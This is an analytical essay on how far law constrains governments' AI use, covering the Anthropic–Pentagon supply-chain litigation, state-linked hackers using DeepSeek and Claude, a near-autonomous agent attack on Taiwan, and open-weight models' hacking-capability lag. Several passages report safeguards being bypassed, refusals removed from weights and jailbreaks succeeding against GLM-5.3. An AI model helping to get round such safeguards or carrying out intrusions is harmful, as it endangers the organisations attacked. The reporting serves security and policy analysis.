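In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejection of the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges nonetheless accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer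 some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, suggesting that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government could not show that the company had any means of doing so. Two days after writing the memorandum, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin also struck down orders by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, MeriTalk reported.

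On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Lin's judgment, which concerned the other statute, remained in effect.

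### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes partly explains this. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the Supply Chain Security Act refers to "any person". Both use words that suggest bad intentions, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", but the D.C. Circuit's majority held that a supplier can manipulate a system or deny its use without any ill will. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in words quoted by CCIA. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

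The judges also saw the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that an installed model does not change and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that needs a new model every few months depends on its supplier's future decisions, even if its current copy is safe from interference. But this is true with any AI supplier, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque.

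Supporters of the Pentagon see the issue as one of control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts should review national security claims and that a company may decline the government's business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that soldiers depend on. CCIA worries that the D.C. Circuit's reading turns ordinary licence terms into a security threat. If so, a company that wants to limit how the military uses its model may do better to refuse the contract altogether.

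The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 3 September, a week after Lin's judgment, a senior official reaffirmed the blacklisting. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) noted that the administration was not entirely united on the company. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* quotes Michael saying Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". This was correct, because no court had suspended the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

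### What the supplier's refusal achieved

Winning every remaining appeal might not restore Anthropic's two restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her judgment does not require it to buy Claude. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers by June, and OpenAI's and Google's models were going onto its classified networks. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the rest of the classified work would soon follow.

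So the refusal caused the Pentagon several months of work and some inconvenience, and made the disagreement public. But one supplier's terms can prevent a military use only if no other acceptable supplier will allow it. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many others had never raised such concerns. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still replaced Anthropic. If every leading developer had refused, the government might still have invoked the Defense Production Act or used an open-weight model.

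The government had much more power than Anthropic. In June it used an export directive to get Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide in one evening, while Anthropic had no way to switch off any copy on the Pentagon's systems. The government also still wanted the company's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, after the designation.

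The dispute was about who should decide whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing. The facts before the court include no instance of either use. The dispute is therefore evidence that a company's rules bind a government only weakly, but not that the government was about to break those rules.

### What still limits a government's own AI

A military that is exempt from an AI law must still follow the constitution, the laws of war, procurement rules and internal directives, whoever supplies the software. Outsiders find it much harder to check compliance with some of these than with others.

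Courts can uncover a lot once someone sues. The California lawsuit forced the Pentagon to disclose its reasoning, and the government then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into its models. But Anthropic was a wealthy company that knew what the government had done to it. People under secret surveillance usually don't know about it, which can stop them from suing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Judges also defer to officials on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case.

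Procurement law requires written records, but most of them stay inside government. Before using section 3252, the defence secretary must consult officials, explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and notify Congress. The Pentagon conceded making procedural errors, and its letters to Congress did not describe any less intrusive measures it had considered. The public learned this through the lawsuit. In Europe, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems must already meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that this was enough for systems that keep changing after delivery.

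The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and prohibit attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whether or not software chose the target. After a strike, journalists and investigators can count the dead and examine weapon fragments, but they normally can't see what the software recommended or how long an officer considered it. A 1977 treaty requires its members to check whether new weapons are lawful, but doesn't require them to publish the results. The United States has not joined that treaty, though it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

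DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known internal rule on the subject, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The January 2023 version does not ban these weapons but requires realistic testing and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. An autonomous weapon that passed review could therefore count as a lawful use, which is one reason Anthropic's restriction went further than the Pentagon's own rules.

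The directive is public, but the reviews happen inside the Pentagon, and outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce an internal policy. The department's leaders can also rewrite the directive. In his January memorandum, which changed the terms for every new AI contract, Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" in the department's approach to responsible AI.

Congress could limit the Pentagon more firmly than a supplier or a directive can. A statute banning autonomous killing or AI-assisted mass surveillance would apply to every model the Pentagon used, whoever supplied it, and a new defence secretary could not withdraw the ban. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then exclude those uses. Most of the public would still depend on congressional committees, inspectors general and leaks to learn whether the Pentagon was obeying the statute.

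## What one country's law can do about another government's AI

Congress could ban the Pentagon from using AI for autonomous killing, but it has no such authority over the Chinese army. Suppose a foreign ministry outside Europe uses a large AI model in its own data centre to write fake news stories for German readers. The German parliament and the EU can pass laws against this, but the ministry's staff, computers and money are all in another country, under another government's control.

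### Writing a law and enforcing it

International law gives states a lot of freedom to legislate about conduct abroad if it has some connection with them, such as harm on their own territory. Germany could make it a crime to run a disinformation campaign against German voters from anywhere in the world. Its power to enforce that law outside Germany is much narrower. In the classic case, a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that it was entitled to. But the court held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer only because he had sailed on to Constantinople, where the police arrested him.

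German police would therefore need permission from the ministry's government, which is the suspect. Foreign authorities' decisions are likewise not automatically enforceable in Europe, according to European Data Protection Board guidelines described in heise online's *EU data experts urge caution with info requests from outside the EU*.

State immunity is a second obstacle, and it would remain even if the ministry owned a building in Berlin. A country's courts generally can't try another state for its governmental acts, and a separate rule protects state property from seizure. The International Court of Justice applied both rules in 2012, after Italian courts let victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany and approved a legal charge on a German cultural centre on Lake Como. The court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity in both cases, and that the seriousness of the crimes did not remove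 that immunity.

Most countries make an exception to foreign governments' immunity for commercial activity. If a government sold access to its model, a customer could probably sue it over the contract like any other supplier. Using the model to draft speeches or spread propaganda is much harder to describe as commerce. Some countries also allow claims for injuries on their own territory, but their courts disagree about whether this covers hacking from abroad. An American citizen in Maryland accused Ethiopia's government of infecting his computer with spyware, and in 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed his case because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. The English High Court let a similar claim against Saudi Arabia proceed in 2022. A claimant who wins must still find government property that is not immune from seizure.

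Private contractors are easier to sue than the governments that hire them. In 2021 an American appeals court held that NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, could not claim its customers' sovereign immunity. Several of the groups that hack for the Chinese state are also private contractors.

### What the EU's AI Act covers abroad

The foreign ministry doesn't offer its model on the European market, so the Act's duties for general-purpose models don't apply to it. But according to the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act also covers foreign public authorities that run an AI system for their own work if its output is used in the Union. If the ministry's embassy in Paris relied on the system's summaries, the Act might well apply. Somebody who reads a fake news story is less clearly "using" the output. The ministry could also invoke the national security exemption.

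Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* describes a further exemption for foreign public authorities that work with the EU under agreements on police and judicial cooperation. Recital 22, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, makes the European authorities that use the results accountable for using them lawfully. If a foreign police force used AI to identify a suspect and sent the result to police in Spain, for example, the duty would fall on the Spanish police, whom a European court can compel.

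The Act is much stronger against a foreign company that sells to Europeans. According to Bird & Bird, such suppliers must appoint a representative in the Union, which gives regulators someone to contact. The company also has European revenue to lose, whether it is Chinese or American, private or state-owned, and it would give up that revenue if it left the market to escape the Act. Whether or not it leaves, its own government could go on using the same model at home.

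### What governments are known to run

The strongest public evidence about other governments' AI is published research, official announcements and recovered files. Much of what people say about secret capabilities is inferred from these sources.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama, an open-weight model made by the American company Meta. They described it in their paper as a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce that in China. The paper did not show whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

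Larger claims about China rest on less public evidence. Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had combined military and civilian AI resources to strengthen its cyberwarfare (Taipei Times, 2024). The bureau has intelligence sources that outsiders lack, but this is an adversary's assessment. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible" China privately had very good models, though he was guessing. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in the same article that China lacked the advanced chips and data to compete at the frontier.

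Russia's defence ministry announced a department for AI development in 2022. The following year, state-controlled Sberbank launched its GigaChat model, although the United States had already imposed full blocking sanctions on the bank. Sanctions may have made the model worse or more expensive, but they did not prevent it. Some evidence suggests that Russian state hackers have also used other countries' models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that relied on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team attributed the software, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The software accessed the model through Hugging Face, an American hosting company, so a company subject to American law could have cut off that access.

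Iran's government unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. Outsiders can only infer how much the country's army or intelligence services use it. Iranian state-backed hackers are known to have used foreign services. Google reported that year that they were the heaviest users of its Gemini chatbot among the state-backed groups it tracked.

North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The regime clearly wanted people to believe this, and a report of a test is weak evidence of how well the drones worked. The same month, the news site Daily NK, citing unnamed sources, reported that North Korea was setting up a research centre for AI-assisted hacking under its military intelligence agency.

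All four governments pursue AI as state policy, and their hackers use whatever they can get, including American and Chinese commercial models. This evidence does not show that the four governments run models as strong as the best American ones.

### Chinese hackers and DeepSeek

In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers* (Uren, 2025) predicted that the company's models would give Chinese cyber spies a home-grown tool. Eighteen months later, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said this had happened. State-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models, according to *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

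TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from the hackers' operations. One group, which it calls Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. A second, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used.

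This is good evidence that the groups use DeepSeek, but weaker evidence for the doubling. TeamT5 published no starting figure, and attacks might have increased partly because the groups had more staff or more orders from the government. A broader count by Taiwan's government rose only 6% in 2025, to an average of 2.6 million cyberattacks a day from China, according to CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). That count includes vast numbers of routine attempts and ends before 2026, so it doesn't contradict TeamT5, which follows particular groups.

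The hackers had not chosen the most capable models. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said Western models were "highly sought-after" but their safeguards were much harder to bypass. Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, seemed to cost too much to run. Some hackers used American models anyway. One group, Slime22, got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, and used it inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese start-up with about ten employees had used ChatGPT to help develop a hacking tool during an attack on a Western think tank. The start-up sold its software to at least four hacking groups.

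Law had some indirect influence here. An American court can compel OpenAI and Anthropic, but not DeepSeek, to hand over records. Lee (2026) adds in *Dark models* that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models, which makes such attacks harder to trace. The hackers work for the same government that could order DeepSeek to investigate. TeamT5's work gave potential victims some warning but didn't stop any of the three groups.

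### The July attack on Taiwan

The Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government in which AI did much more of the work. The attack used up to eight AI agents, which are AI models that a program lets take actions, such as running software, and choose the next action based on the result. Over four days in July 2026, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted a nuclear safety agency, government suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

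Dream found out about the attack because the attackers had left an archive of nearly 1,400 files online, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The files named two open-source programs for running agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Such programs organise an agent's work but rely on a separate AI model, and Lee notes that Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. Some news reports nevertheless attributed the attack to open-source models. The model may have been a downloaded copy, or a hosted one whose safeguards the attackers had bypassed. Taiwan could not ask a supplier to cut off the attackers' access without knowing who the supplier was.

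Nobody has officially identified the attackers. The files contained simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, and outside experts suspected a Chinese group, public or private. Neither Dream nor Taiwan's government confirmed this. The digital ministry said only that the attacks came from overseas and combined ordinary hacking methods with AI agents. It added that the affected government bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

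Several experts also rejected the description of the attack as fully autonomous. In SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, Kevin Surace of the security company TokenCore said that people had still chosen the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. Dream itself called the attack "near-autonomous" and said that building such a system took considerable skill. There were therefore people to prosecute if they could be found, but by mid-August the published investigations had named no suspect. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, saw "significant gaps" in every country's legal frameworks and technical defences. New laws could help Taiwan to protect its own systems, but an unidentified person overseas has little reason to obey them.

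### The seizure of QTFY's platforms

American authorities had a clearer success on 26 August 2026, when they seized, with a court's permission, internet domains that a Chinese group called QTFY used for two hacking platforms. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter then sent the hackers' traffic through infected devices to hide where it came from. The victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026).

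QTFY worked for a private company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had followed the group since 2018 and that it exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Both platforms stopped working because their programmers had written the domain names into the software, which used them to communicate and to check users' identities. The FBI could therefore disable the platforms without entering China, using only a court order and, presumably, domain companies that would obey it.

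The case is often told alongside the other two, but it isn't about AI. Lee points out that human engineers built QScan years before anyone could give the job to an AI agent. The case shows what American law can do about state-directed hacking when the hackers depend on something American authorities can reach. A government that runs a model on its own computers and communicates through its own network offers no similar target.

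The seizure may not have set QTFY back for long. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that QScan had filled a database with nearly a decade of internet scans, which taking over a domain does not delete. This was the third network of hijacked devices serving Chinese state hackers that the United States had disrupted since December 2023. One of the earlier two had operated for more than four years before it was disrupted. After the FBI disrupted the other, a sister network more than doubled in size. Uren still thinks disruption is worthwhile, but he expects the Americans to keep discovering and disrupting networks and the Chinese to keep rebuilding them.

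### How governments obtain restricted models

A government that can't buy the best foreign models can download open-weight ones, use hosted ones under false names, or try to distill or steal the restricted ones.

Distillation requires only access to a model's answers. Somebody sends a hosted model many requests, keeps the responses, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities, though seldom all, and its developers avoid part of the cost of developing them independently. Providers' terms usually prohibit this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

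Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, but the rule failed to keep out determined customers. The case does not show that the Chinese government ordered the distillation, though the government could still benefit because its army and hackers can use the resulting models, particularly if the developers publish the weights. Anthropic can close the accounts it detects and could in principle sue for breach of contract, but a California court would struggle to collect damages from a company whose property is in Hangzhou.

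Stealing a model's weights would give a government the whole model, and it could then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The thief might be a hacker or an employee with access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain the weights. It concluded that no developer could yet protect its weights against the most determined attacks by the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

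In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. The stolen files described chips and data centres, not model weights. American law could punish Ding because he lived in California, but it could not punish anyone in China who had hoped to use the files.

Domestic law can help keep an AI model from a foreign government by requiring the company that holds it to protect it against theft. The EU's AI Act places this duty on providers of the most capable models, and any country that hosts a frontier developer could do the same. The law doesn't bind the foreign government, but that government won't get the model if the company's security is good enough. The RAND study suggests that present security would not stop a top-level operation, though it might well stop a weaker state or force a strong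 one to spend more.

### What indictments and sanctions cost

Foreign states may be immune, but the people who work for them can be arrested when they travel. Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* (2026) reports that Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged contract hacker, in Milan in July 2025 at the request of the United States. Italy extradited him in April 2026. American prosecutors allege that China's Ministry of State Security directed him to steal research on COVID-19, and that he took part in HAFNIUM, a campaign that compromised thousands of computers worldwide. According to *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, the nine-count indictment concerns intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021, which means he was arrested about five years after the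 first alleged intrusion.

Most people charged with hacking for a foreign government remain in their own country. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, and two alleged government officials. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* also announced the seizure of the domain i-Soon used to advertise its business, but the defendants were still at large. An indictment limits where defendants can travel and may discourage talented graduates from joining such a company.

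Contractors have more to lose than a ministry does. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, in September 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that hackers working for Integrity Technology Group in Beijing had assembled. Four months later the US Treasury sanctioned the company. The sanctions blocked any property it had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. Integrity Technology has investors to worry about as well, since its shares are listed in Shanghai. QTFY's employer also had customers besides the Chinese government. Such companies risk a penalty for hacking even if no American court can ever summon their main client.

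It is unclear whether the penalties deter the client. China has kept hiring contractors through years of indictments, but nobody can observe how many it would have hired without the indictments. The penalties probably matter most to small companies and to individuals who hope to work abroad. The investigations also help potential victims directly. On the day of the QTFY seizure, the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and an American military cyber unit in publishing a warning about the group's activity.

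None of these measures relies on an AI law, and a statute such as SB 53 would add nothing to the case against Xu.

### China's rules for its own developers

The Chinese government can easily give DeepSeek an order, while Washington and Brussels can't. It regulates its developers quite heavily, but for its own purposes, which don't always make other countries safer. Since 2021, for example, companies that sell network products in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. This encourages them to fix the flaws, but Chinese spies may also learn about flaws that foreign users haven't fixed yet. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the Ministry of State Security can see such reports.

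On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese developer would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface, AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, developers must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI".

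The draft could restrict some foreign criminals and armies that no American law can reach, if China adopts it. The Chinese government might also prefer foreigners to use hosted models for reasons other than safety, such as monitoring them. The restrictions concern exports, so they would not stop a Chinese ministry or its contractors from using any model at home. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The restrictions would also have little effect on models already in circulation, because the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, which would include the DeepSeek models that anyone can download today.

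## Downloadable models and what is lost after release

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to help him break into a hospital's network. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If it doesn't, a filter that checks requests and answers may block the reply. If the filter fails, the provider may spot the attempt later in its logs, close the account and give the records to the police. The provider can also improve the filter or retrain the model, so that the next person who tries the same thing fails. As a last resort, it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

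If the man runs a downloaded copy on his own server, the developer can do none of this, and releasing a safer version does not change the copy he already has. Only the trained refusals come with the download, and he can change them because they are part of the weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the loss of control is permanent, and anyone who has the weights can often reverse trained refusals easily. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May showing that this can also be done quickly.

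Many people who use open-weight models don't have a suitable server, so they use a company that hosts the model. That company can filter and monitor its customers, but the developer can't make it do so if the licence lets anyone host the model. A few companies sell access to models with the refusals removed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the analyst Florian Brand discussed two of them in a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026).

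A government can order a domestic company to change or switch off a hosted model at any time. It can also stop the company from publishing the model's weights, but once they are published, it has to deal separately with everyone who holds a copy, including people it can't identify.

### Measuring the capability lag

How much this matters depends on what the downloadable models can do. Researchers often express the difference between open-weight and closed models as a capability lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar test results.

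AISI did this for hacking. It tested two Chinese models that it thought might lead the open-weight field, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. Each model attempted 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight called for about ten years' experience, and the rest lay in between. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.)

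GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without enough protections. By June, people could download a model with similar results and run it with no protections.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack by themselves. It built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the best at hacking even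 when it came out. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

No security staff watched the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that reached step 11 there might not get that far inside a well-defended company. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has fewer such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got past V4-Pro's occasional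 refusals. The study covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with thousands of possible targets might reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model at 2% of the price. This could help explain why the Chinese groups that TeamT5 tracked used DeepSeek.

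The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about level with Opus 4.6 in hacking ability and with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability. CAISI combines results from many tests into a single score, and 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has about a 91% chance.

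Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general lag at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
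|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

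The lag seems to have shortened since 2025 on AISI's tests, but the Epoch figure is a reason for caution about extending the trend. A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. GLM-5.2 came out only two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it scored much lower on ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The best closed models had improved abruptly in the spring, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would improve as abruptly.

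### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it trailed those two but beat the other models Z.ai tested.

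Outside testers mostly supported these figures, which came from the developer. CAISI concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests, in which GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. In a similar test in the spring, by contrast, Mythos Preview had taken full control of the target software for 21 of 41 flaws, while the only other model to succeed at all did so for two (Anthropic, *exploit evals*). A model with comparable ability became downloadable less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to it.

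*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose and ran these tests. It competes with Z.ai and sells hosted models at higher prices, so it benefits if customers think that open-weight models are dangerous. The comparison of safeguards depends on Anthropic alone, unlike the finding about GLM-5.3's ability.

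That comparison matters mainly for people who use the hosted versions. CAISI found GLM-5.2's refusals rather uneven. The model declined most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing exploits step by step, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on misuse because it left the trained refusals in place. Someone with the weights can remove them, even from a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests.

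Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would hinder criminals as well as legitimate users.

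Epoch AI tried something closer to a real attack. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. A user could have had files stolen just by visiting a malicious web page. A Russian summary of the work, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), says the attack worked against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October and took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop. The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 on it. Epoch told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla fixed the flaw in the next version.

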